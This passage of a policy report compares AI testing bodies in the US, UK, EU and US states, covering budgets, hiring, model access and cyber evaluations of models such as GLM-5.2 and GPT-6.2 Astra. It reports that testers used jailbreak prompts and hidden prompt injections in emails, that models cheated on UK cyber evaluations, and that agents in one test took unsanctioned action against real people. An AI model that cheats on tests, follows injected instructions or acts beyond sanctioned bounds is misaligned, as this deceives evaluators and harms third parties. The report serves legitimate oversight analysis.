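Figures for federal spending on AI testing vary because they cover different things. The 2026 appropriations law, which Trump signed on 23 January according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), gave NIST $1.85 billion. The statement accompanying the law reserved "no less than $55,000,000" of this for AI, Federal Budget IQ reported. That money pays for AI research and measurement throughout NIST. The centre's share is $10 million, or 18% of NIST's AI money and about 0.5% of its total budget.

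Transformer's figure of about $15 million for 2026 includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan to the centre from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to federal technology.

This also explains most of the disagreement over how the centre compares with its British counterpart. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, puts the UK body's budget at about eight times the centre's $10 million. Transformer, which counts the loan, puts it at almost six times the centre's funding. Both comparisons imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

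The centre's headcount is harder to establish. NIST's careers page describes the centre's six teams as small but does not give the number of employees, in total or by city. Transformer reports that the UK body has more than three times as many employees. The budget suggests a rough limit. If each employee costs $250,000 a year in salary and benefits, $10 million would pay for 40 people and $15 million for 60, with nothing left for computing. Guest researchers and staff paid from other budgets could raise the total.

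### The office in San Francisco

The centre has responded to the clustering of AI expertise by keeping an office in downtown San Francisco as well as one in Washington. The San Francisco office helps with recruitment and lets testers meet a developer's safety team in person when a result needs explaining.

The centre requires staff to work in person and be US citizens, which limits this advantage. It can recruit easily in two metropolitan areas, but candidates in Seattle or New York, which both have more workers with AI skills than Washington, would usually have to move.

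Even so, Transformer describes the centre's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington and names Paul Christiano, the centre's head of AI safety, who once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. It is hard to judge how much the San Francisco office helped with recruitment without knowing how many employees work there. Only some of the posts require frontier expertise. In December 2025 CAISI was looking for AI engineers and researchers, but also for structural biologists, biosecurity experts and measurement specialists, who are less concentrated in the Bay Area.

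### How the centre tested a Chinese model

The centre's evaluation of GLM-5.2, a model from the Beijing company Z.ai, shows what this work involves. Z.ai released the model on 16 June 2026 with open weights, so anyone could download the numbers that determine how it behaves. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes the tests in enough detail to follow them.

The testers got access easily by downloading the weights from a public website. They ran the model on rented cloud servers with Nvidia's H200, B200 and B300 chips rather than through Z.ai's own online service. They used a compressed version because Z.ai seems to give its customers that version, and then repeated two of the company's published tests. Their scores matched the company's, so they could be fairly confident that a low score on other tests would not be due to a faulty installation.

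For comparison, the testers ran American models through the developers' online services. They needed special access to test three of the models, Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, without the outer layer of safeguards that blocks dangerous requests from the public. With those safeguards on, a refusal could have looked like a lack of ability.

They then set the models nine capability tests. Six of them appear below, with scores in per cent.

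| Test | Task | GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine into attacks | 21.4 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF Archive Diamond | Solve difficult hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| PortBench | Rewrite a program in another programming language | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fix reported faults in public software | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
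| GPQA Diamond | Answer graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 | Solve advanced school mathematics problems | 98.6 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The mathematics and science tests hardly separate the models, because all four score above 90%. The two software tests reveal more. GLM-5.2 came within six points of GPT-5.5 on SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems are public, but was 36 points behind on PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. Developers can train on public problems, deliberately or by accident, so a private test gives a better idea of how a model handles new work. PortBench also sets a different kind of task, which could account for some of the gap.

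Each model had a fixed budget. On PortBench and the hacking puzzles, the budget was one million "weighted tokens", a measure of the text a model reads and writes that gives the most weight to what it writes. On ExploitBench, each model could send up to 300 messages per task. A larger budget might have raised the scores.

To combine the results, the testers borrowed a method from school examinations called item response theory. It gives each model an ability, θ, and each task a difficulty, δ, and estimates both from the pattern of successes and failures. The chance that a model solves a task is

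p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI plots models' ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time, so a model 400 points stronger would solve it about 91% of the time. With this method, CAISI can compare models that took different sets of tests. The overall ranking used 15 tests and 35 models.

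CAISI concluded that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier, in overall ability, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released four months earlier, in hacking. Z.ai, the model's developer, had placed its coding ability between that of Opus 4.7 and 4.8. CAISI agreed that it was probably the best open-weight model for coding, but found that it scored well below even Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

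Further tests covered safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when the testers added well-known prompts for getting round refusals. But it refused none of ten exploit-building tasks that didn't state a malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did, and in more detail. In another test the team hid an attacker's instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents to see whether the model would follow them. None of the publicly known attacks worked, but the testers' automated search for new attacks succeeded sooner against GLM-5.2 than against the American models.

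CAISI finished its evaluation 22 days after the model's release. It did not say how many people worked on it, how many chips they used or what the work cost. The evaluation must have required at least engineers who could run a very large model, security specialists, biologists and someone skilled in statistics, which is a lot to ask of a centre with perhaps a few dozen employees.

The results have limits, most of which CAISI acknowledges. The biology test measured whether the model answered and how fully, but not whether the answers were correct. The safeguard tests used only prompts, although anyone who downloads the weights can remove the model's refusals altogether. Small differences in score also mean little. GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on ExploitBench in this report but 24% in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published later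 that month.

That joint report also shows how access affects the depth of a test. The Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July but had not yet published its weights. The testers reported within a week, but the way the model was hosted limited them to a few cyber tests, and they based their estimate of its overall hacking ability on ExploitBench alone. Their most informative exercise was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the best American models averaged 28.5 steps. The network had no defenders, so success there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-protected company.

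### A chemistry test from Scale AI

The centre can do more with its budget by having partners do some of the work. It has had an agreement with Scale AI, a San Francisco training-data company, since February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes their first joint product, DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions about knowledge with both legitimate and harmful uses, such as how to synthesise a protein. The questions contain no obvious sign of bad intent.

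The government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of security risks, while Scale contributed its experience of building tests. Experts selected the questions, and reviewers with doctoral-level knowledge checked them. Scale then tested about 30 frontier models, which answered about half the questions correctly on average. The best scored 67%. More worryingly, models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous. Scale's researchers expected refusals to become more common as the risk rose and the benefit fell, but they did not find that pattern.

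Scale keeps the questions private so that developers cannot train on them. The arrangement gives the government a test that would otherwise take up much of a small team's time. But Scale does business with companies whose models it is helping to assess, and it would like to build similar tests in other fields. The centre therefore needs its own chemists and evaluators to check the questions and grading.

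### Two directors in three months

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns to run the centre, but he lost the job within days. Burns had been a researcher at both OpenAI and Anthropic, and few candidates could have known more about frontier models. Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* reported that the administration pushed him out after four days because of his ties to Anthropic. Transformer also reported that the White House intervened, partly out of hostility to Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reported instead that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department chose someone else. An official thanked him and said only that the department had decided to change direction.

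If the first account is right, Burns's removal had little to do with ordinary conflict-of-interest rules. So few companies train frontier experts that a political quarrel with one of them rules out a large part of the field, wherever that company is based.

His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in the first Trump administration, according to The Daily Signal's *SCOOP* (2026). Fall resigned in July after about three months. The Commerce Department confirmed the departure to CyberScoop without explaining it, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head. The Democratic congressman Khanna (2026) wrote to the Commerce Secretary the following month, citing reports that the White House had forced out both men and asking why. The centre still had no permanent director in November.

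### Executive Order 14409 and the halt to publishing

Between those two departures, Trump gave the most important new work in federal model testing to other agencies. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), does not mention the centre. Trump signed it on 2 June and gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to set up a new process.

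They had to develop classified tests of how well models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials, which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask for a decision while a model is still in development. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before sharing it with other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government and the developer choose those partners together. The process is voluntary, and the order states that it does not authorise compulsory licensing of models.

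The three bodies must consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director, along with several White House officials. This consultation is the centre's only formal way to contribute under the order, though it may do more in practice. Transformer reported that officials expected the centre to have a "crucial" role in the voluntary standards, and Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) also described it as part of the system for testing models before release. But the centre's mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, and the test that now matters most for hacking is classified. The NSA is headquartered in Maryland, across the country from most frontier developers, so the administration evidently cared more about secrecy and experience with cyberattacks than about being close to developers.

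The order provides no new money, and the Congressional Research Service warned that it would miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no qualified outsider to catch mistakes. Liu proposes using federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for money. NIST would publish the criteria for choosing trusted partners.

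Later in June, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told the centre to pause public reports on its model reviews while they implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the administration to reconsider in a letter of 30 June, arguing that published findings help American researchers and warn businesses about insecure Chinese models (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026).

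The centre still published some work early in the pause, releasing its GLM-5.2 report on 17 July and the joint assessment of Kimi K3 six days later. Khanna complained in August that the centre's recent reports no longer covered Chinese propaganda and censorship, although it was supposed to study them and publish its findings as appropriate under Trump's AI Action Plan. The GLM-5.2 report has no section on the subject. By November, ABC News was reporting that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

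Secrecy is partly justified, because a detailed account of how a model broke into a network could help criminals, and published questions soon become useless as tests. But the GLM-5.2 report gave scores, methods and limitations without revealing the private questions. Stopping publication entirely also prevents outside experts from finding errors in the centre's work, which is a serious loss for a small team.

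### Closer to the White House

In October, Reuters relayed a report from the news site The Information that the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Six months earlier, the Commerce Secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official said that poor coordination with Commerce had shown why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to decisions about AI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

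The critics worry that political appointees could change or bury a test result to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that the public needs nonpartisan or bipartisan experts in such institutions. There is no public evidence that anyone has altered the centre's findings. But the White House has reportedly removed a director because of the director's former employer and stopped the centre's reports, so outsiders have little reason to assume they would hear about an unwelcome result.

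Supporters of the move argue that it could bring the centre more influence and perhaps more money. Events earlier in 2026 support the argument about influence. The Commerce Department used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the centre seems to have tested one of them only days before. Yet according to Transformer, the centre's evaluations had little effect on the decision, which came out of a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. If the centre's experts had taken part in the discussions, they might at least have explained what the model could do.

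The argument about money is weaker. Congress sets the centre's budget, and the 2026 agreement gave NIST hundreds of millions of dollars more than the White House had requested, according to Federal Budget IQ. The president's support might still help in future years, but a place in the president's office gives little protection, as the takeover of the US Digital Service shows.

A compromise would be to let the centre advise the White House directly and require it by law to publish its results, except for dangerous details. Officials could then use its advice without controlling what everyone else learned.

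### What a larger centre would cost

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes an enlarged version of the centre, called CAISI+. It would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run, which is about seven to fifteen times the centre's current appropriation. It would recruit 80 to 150 technical staff, with faster hiring and higher pay than ordinary federal rules allow. Its director would advise the president on AI risks and could send urgent warnings to the National Security Council.

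Much of the proposal concerns secure computing. Some tests require a model's weights, not just access to the developer's online service, so the centre would have to store a copy, which foreign governments would have strong reasons to steal. The memo suggests that 128 to 512 advanced chips could be enough, far fewer than developers use for training. But it recommends running the most sensitive tests on computers with no outside connection, protected well enough to resist attacks by other states, and such a facility takes a long time to build.

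A secure facility would also make location more important. The centre tested GLM-5.2 on rented servers that its staff could reach from either office, but staff in San Francisco could not log in to an isolated computer in Maryland. If Congress paid for the facility, its site would determine which experts could work there without moving.

Congress has discussed smaller increases. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill, would authorise $100 million for the centre. Another, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish the centre in law and raise its funding to $20 million, the most that House rules then allowed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI told Transformer that this would let the centre do roughly its present work "maybe a little bit better, and a little bit more". OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The request may be sincere,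 though a developer would also benefit from a respected federal tester that has no power to stop a release.

A larger budget or a permanent place in law would not by itself give the centre a right to inspect models. The CAISI+ memo recommends only that the White House study whether existing laws provide such powers and report any gaps to Congress.

Weak political support has limited the centre more than any other constraint. The administration removed a well-qualified director, stopped most of the centre's publishing and put the NSA in charge of the main cyber test, while Congress gave the centre only $10 million. The lack of a legal right of access is the second most serious constraint, and has mattered less because several major developers have so far agreed to cooperate. Low pay and the citizenship rule make recruitment harder, but distance has mattered little since the centre opened an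 office in San Francisco.

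## The UK AI Security Institute and the EU AI Office

CAISSI is short of money and has no right to see a model that its developer wants to withhold. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) in London also lacks that right, but it is better funded and has more than 100 technical staff. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission in Brussels, does have the right but has struggled to hire people with the skills to use it. Both London and Brussels are over 5,000 miles from San Francisco, so the difference in hiring suggests that distance from the Bay Area is not the main obstacle to recruitment.

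### How Britain built a testing team

UK AISI grew out of a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between then prime minister Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article. Sunak announced the institute that November. Two later prime ministers, both from the rival Labour Party, have kept it going.

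In May 2024 the AI Security Institute had just over 30 staff in London. By August 2025 it employed about 250 people, about 90 of them technical, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. The institute now says it has more than 100 technical staff. The Star gives a total of roughly 100 employees, but that figure probably counts only technical staff.

The institute receives £66 million a year, about $88 million, while CAISSI's appropriation is $10 million. The institute also has priority access to the government's programme of AI computing clusters and supercomputers, worth over £1.5 billion. It shares those machines with other researchers, but with priority access its testers are unlikely to lack the computing power to run a model.

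The AI Security Institute uses a workaround to raise pay for technical staff. Its *Expression of Interest*, a job advertisement, divides each salary into a base and a "technical allowance". The lowest listed level pays at least £65,000, with a base of £39,850 and an allowance of at least £25,150. The highest pays £145,000, with a base of £74,605 and an allowance of £70,395, nearly half the total. The employer's pension contribution of 28.97% applies only to the base, which saves the government about £20,000 a year on each employee at the highest level. The job is also outside the pay framework that covers other digital specialists in the civil service, so the institute could raise its offers without raising their pay.

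The salaries are still modest. At the exchange rate The Star used, £145,000 is about $195,000, slightly less than the US federal cap, though senior leaders can earn more. London wages may be lower than San Francisco's, which would make these salaries more competitive locally. Even so, The Star reported that many of the institute's staff had turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies for what some called a "tour of duty".

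The UK AI Security Institute offers recruits early access to several companies' models, freedom to publish, and colleagues who know the field. Geoffrey Irving, who had led teams in industry, left Google DeepMind to become its chief scientist. Jade Leung, its first chief technology officer, had run OpenAI's governance team. Xander Davies, a 25-year-old American, joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco, and leads the team that tries to break through models' safeguards. Good recruits attract others, so the first few senior appointments probably mattered more than their number suggests.

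The institute also sponsors visas and opens its technical posts to almost all nationalities, whereas CAISI employs only US citizens. However, security vetting usually requires recent residence in Britain, with a minimum of two years for the two more common levels and ten for the highest, according to the AI Security Institute. A researcher who arrives from California can start on unclassified work at once but may have to wait years to see the most sensitive material.

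Avoiding conflicts of interest was expensive at the UK institute too. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who co-founded and now chairs it, was an early backer of Anthropic and sold his stake after joining. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion at the start of 2023 to nearly $900 billion by May 2026.

Staff who come for a tour of duty also leave. Irving is no longer chief scientist, and Leung gave up her full-time posts at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). With 100 technical staff, the institute can lose a leader without losing the record of which tests gave misleading results, which would be harder for a team of 20.

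### London and San Francisco

London was a good place to set up the institute. DeepMind was founded there in 2010, four years before Google bought it, and its researchers can join the institute without leaving the city. The evaluator Apollo Research also started in London. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes Britain as home to top AI talent in companies, universities and government.

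In May 2024 the UK institute announced an office in San Francisco, to open that summer with a research director and a small technical team. Computer Weekly's *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch* gave the reasons as access to local talent, closer relations with OpenAI and Anthropic, and cooperation with the American institute that later became CAISI.

Little evidence suggests that the American office drove the institute's growth. The institute's careers page now lists the workplace for technical staff as central London or, in some cases, a government office in one of six other British towns and cities, including Bristol and Edinburgh. It does not mention San Francisco. The American office may still have helped with introductions, but the institute evidently built most of its team in Britain.

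### What it took to test GPT-6.2 Astra

In December 2026 the institute published the results of its hardest hacking test so far, which illustrate what its funding pays for.

The test took place on a practice network, or "cyber range". In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an earlier range, which simulated a small, weakly defended company. That range has 32 steps and would take a skilled human about 20 hours. The testers had left a route through the network for models to find, and they needed a harder test once a model had found it.

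According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, they spent five months designing, building and securing the replacement, called Zero Energy. The security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, reviewed its design. The network followed many of the practices experts recommend to real companies. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the institute's Cyber and Autonomous Systems team, describes the aim as finding out whether a model could discover and exploit a way in that nobody had planted.

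The team tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off.

| Model | Result | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Failed every attempt | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in all 12 runs | 15.4 hours | $168 |

Besides running known hacking tools, the two Astra models formed and tested hypotheses and built or repaired tools of their own. The institute had not seen this on its ranges before. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that the team had expected the range to hold "for a lot longer".

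The result doesn't mean that a member of the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra to break into a well-run company. The public version has safeguards, and Zero Energy, like the network in the Kimi K3 test, had no defenders. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that a setup error gave the model a head start. But GPT-5.6 Sol never got through the range, so the range was not simply easy, and the two generations of OpenAI's models clearly differ a lot in ability.

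At the median prices, the 23 successful runs would have cost about $7,000 in model use. Nearly all the expense was the five months of skilled work beforehand, and the range lost much of its value on first use. The institute can still use it to compare how quickly and cheaply models succeed, but not to measure how much further a model could go. It will therefore have to keep building harder ranges for as long as models keep improving, and a body that hired a few experts for one project would soon have no useful tests.

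Access was as important as staff. OpenAI let the institute test a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra without the safeguards from 10 to 13 November, shortly before the launch. Four days was enough only because the range already existed. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) came out on 1 December, after the launch, so the public learned the result too late to object to the release. OpenAI had already rated the model "Critical" for cyber ability, and the institute's findings supported that rating.

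The institute's other publications show why testing needs experienced people. In July 2026 it reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, so a tester who reads only the final score may count cheating as success. Its researchers also found that raising the usual computing limits changes how capable a model appears. They have sometimes missed things themselves. The institute disclosed that during a routine cyber test in 2026, AI agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", and it then tightened the security of its test systems. Smaller government testers should probably be slow to attempt the most dangerous tests, since even the best-staffed one can lose control of an exercise.

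### Seventeen days without new models

No British law requires developers to give UK AISI anything. Ritchie and colleagues trace this to a policy formed before ChatGPT, when the government asked existing regulators to deal with the uses of AI and chose not to regulate the technology itself. The Labour government elected in 2024 promised to legislate for the most powerful models but had not done so when Ritchie and colleagues wrote. As of November 2026, the institute still had no power to compel companies to share models, according to *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026).

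For nearly three years this mattered little. The institute worked with Anthropic and OpenAI voluntarily, and signed research or testing agreements with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, the institute was the only government body outside the United States to receive it. In return, companies learned about faults in their models. Davies's team, for example, took about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, then told the company how they did it so it could fix the fault.

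On 24 September 2026 Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the institute until American agencies had reviewed them. The administration wanted to make sure US systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to a Reuters story in Deccan Chronicle, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, quoted another justification, "because they're American companies".

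The administration reversed itself after 17 days, according to *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026), which cited the Telegraph. The institute kept working in the meantime and on 28 September published a study of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in simulations. But it had learned that a request from Washington could cut off its supply of new models overnight. Anthropic's cooperation was already incomplete. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026), this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model.

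Geography mattered here because of national borders rather than distance. CAISI's Washington office is more than 2,000 miles from San Francisco, but the White House had no reason to keep American models from American testers. A bigger San Francisco office would not have helped the UK institute. Its proximity to Google DeepMind also protects it less than it might seem, because DeepMind's parent company is American too.

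The institute's website mentions "privileged access" to companies' development approaches, but The Star reported that its researchers do not receive information about how companies train the leading models. The companies may explain some safety methods and keep the rest secret. In any case, they choose what to explain, and the institute is poorly placed to demand more because it relies on their goodwill.

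Ritchie and colleagues propose a flexible regulator for the most advanced AI development. A legal right to test models would make access less dependent on developers' goodwill, but Britain would have to use it carefully because, as Ritchie and colleagues acknowledge, it lacks the EU's power to shape markets. A developer that disliked the terms could delay its British launch and lose fairly little. Cavanaugh and Camilleri would instead make the institute less dependent on early access by having it support private testing firms and research ways to verify what AI systems and their developers do. Both measures are worthwhile, but the government could not use either to find out whether a model due next month can break into a power company.

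### What the EU AI Office can demand

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024, while Britain has not passed a comparable law. The Act requires any company that puts a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, to document the model and publish a summary of its training data. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic steps of arithmetic). Developers of these models must also test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

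These duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The Act delayed the Commission's power to enforce them until 2 August 2026, and gave providers of models already on the market until August 2027 to comply. The Commission also published a voluntary Code of Practice, which companies can follow to show they meet the law. By mid-September 2025, 27 companies had signed it, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

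The AI Office handles enforcement for the Commission. Suppose it suspects that a developer has understated how much a model helps with biological weapons. It can first demand the developer's test records. If those are inconclusive, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access through the developer's API or other technical means, including source code. If the model proves dangerous, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk, restrict the model or withdraw it from the market.

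A developer that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Transformer gives a maximum of 7%, but that rate applies to uses of AI that the Act bans. Even 3% is a serious threat, because for a developer with $40 billion in revenue it comes to $1.2 billion, over 20 times the office's reported budget of €46.5 million (about $55 million).

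The EU AI Act regulates models on the European market and does not give the Commission a general right to test every new model before release. UK AISI had access to GPT-6.2 Astra days before the public did, whereas an EU investigation would more often start with a model that millions of people already use.

### Hiring in Brussels

In autumn 2025 the EU AI Office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit 35 more by the end of the year. They shared well over 100 responsibilities, many of them unrelated to testing models, because the office also promotes AI research and the use of AI in industry. Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued in December 2024 that the compliance and safety units alone needed at least 200 staff.

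The office recruited 27 "technology specialists" in two rounds during 2024. Jan Brauner from Oxford and RAND, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from UK AISI joined its safety unit. But the unit still had no head. The post of lead scientific adviser, who would evaluate general-purpose models, was also vacant about nine months after applications closed.

People who follow EU recruitment gave Transformer several explanations, one of which is citizenship. Everyone who works for the Commission must be an EU citizen, which excludes the Americans, Indians and Chinese who make up much of the field and, since Brexit, the British. The largest pool of frontier expertise near Brussels is in London, two hours away by train, but the office can recruit only the EU citizens there.

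National balance further narrows the choice of candidates. András Baneth, an EU staffing consultant, doubted that any formal rule requires a spread of nationalities, but described an "implicit political desire" for one. Such a preference can be reasonable in an institution that governs 27 countries, but it is awkward for a small technical unit, where the best two candidates for a post may both be French or German.

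The hiring procedure takes several months, and some applicants accept other jobs before it ends, according to Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stronger AI regulation and helps fund Transformer's publisher. Uuk has an interest in a larger office, but his account matches the delays American agencies have reported.

Siddhi Pal of Interface, a European think tank, said that Europe's pool of AI talent was very small to begin with. Many of the best move to the United States for higher pay, and others prefer London, Paris, Cambridge, Amsterdam or Barcelona to Brussels. This preference is the strongest evidence that location contributes to the EU AI Office's difficulty in hiring, though it concerns Brussels' distance from Europe's own AI hubs.

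Finally, the office's recent advertisements offered salaries of about $55,000 to $120,000, and the Commission's rigid pay scales left little room to offer more to a candidate from industry. Tax removes much of the difference between the top of that range and UK AISI's $195,000. A British employee on that salary (£145,000) takes home about £89,000, or $119,000, after income tax and national insurance. EU staff pay a tax to the EU instead of national income tax, and Transformer describes their tax obligations as minimal. An experienced tester might therefore be only somewhat better off at UK AISI than at the office, and would earn a small fraction at either of what a frontier developer pays.

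### Contractors and the scientific panel

The EU AI Office can use contractors to get help from experts it cannot hire. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for about €9 million of technical help with AI safety, including work on how models might assist with cyberattacks or with biological and chemical weapons. A contractor can employ an American in Berkeley or a Briton in London, pay the market rate and start work sooner than the Commission could hire someone. But €9 million would fund UK AISI for less than two months.

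The Act also creates a scientific panel of experts, who must be independent of AI developers. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) lists the panel among the bodies that help coordinate enforcement. Its members can advise the office, help with evaluations and send the office a "qualified alert" when they suspect that a model poses a risk across the EU. An alert can lead to a formal evaluation, so the panel has more influence than OTA's advisers ever had. But the Act requires the Commission to ensure fair geographical representation even on this panel.

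Both arrangements rely on outside experts whose work the regulator must be able to judge, a weakness OTA managed by keeping its own analysts. If a contractor reports on a model's safety, someone in Brussels has to decide whether the test was sound, and a developer facing a large fine will hire excellent people to argue that it was not. The firms best able to do the testing may also have developers as clients.

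### Does distance explain the difference?

UK AISI had twice as many staff as the EU AI Office in 2025, even though Brussels is only about 200 miles further from San Francisco than London is. At least two AI Office employees moved to the institute that year.

| | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|
| Staff in 2025 | About 250, about 90 of them technical | More than 125 |
| Advertised technical pay | About $87,000 to $195,000 | About $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed |
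| Technical jobs open to | Almost all nationalities | EU citizens |
| Access to models | By agreement, often before release | By legal demand, for models on the EU market |
| Penalties it can bring | None | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

The British record is evidence that a government can build a good testing team without being near the Bay Area. It does not show that hubs are irrelevant, because London is one. UK AISI could hire from DeepMind and from nearby universities and research groups, and it might have grown more slowly had it started in Darlington. A government still seems to need to be within reach of some hub, or able to attract people from one.

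Brussels is within reach of several centres of AI expertise. If the AI Office moved to Paris but kept its hiring rules, it would gain some French candidates but still be unable to hire Davies, the American who leads UK AISI's red team. If it stayed in Brussels, opened its technical posts to all nationalities and made offers within weeks, it could compete for much of London's workforce and for Europeans in California. Grosse-Holz's move from UK AISI shows that at least some testers are willing to live in Brussels. Changing the hiring rules would probably help more than moving the office, although nobody has surveyed the candidates who turned it down.

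Hogarth credits the institute's freedom from ordinary bureaucracy, which let it work like a start-up inside government. It also helped that the institute began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's reported budget. Its job was easier in one respect, because it could concentrate on advanced models while the AI Office had to write guidance, negotiate a code with companies and prepare to defend its decisions in court.

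Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for running evaluations, is free, and several other countries' safety institutes already use it. The EU AI Office could start using it immediately, but would still need people who can tell when a model has cheated on a test.

UK AISI's main constraint is its lack of guaranteed legal access to models. It has staff, computing and steady political support, but these would be much less useful if American developers stopped sending it models. The AI Office's main constraint is its own hiring rules, especially the citizenship requirement and the months-long procedure, followed by pay. Its distance from Europe's AI hubs makes recruitment somewhat harder, while its distance from San Francisco has very little effect.

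## California and Utah: state oversight near the labs and far from them

California's officials work in Sacramento, about 90 miles from San Francisco, under SB 53, the country's first law on frontier developers. Utah has no frontier developer, and its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is in Salt Lake City, roughly 600 miles from the Bay Area. If being near experts makes a state regulator much stronger, California should benefit the most, but its law, though more ambitious than Utah's, gives officials tasks that require little of the expertise nearby.

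### What SB 53 requires officials to do

SB 53 mostly imposes duties on companies. The heaviest apply to a "large frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The company must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A catastrophic risk is the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. For each new model, the company must also summarise its risk assessments and state the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved.

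State officials have fewer duties under the law, according to its text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI legislation.

| Office | Must | May |
|---|---|---|
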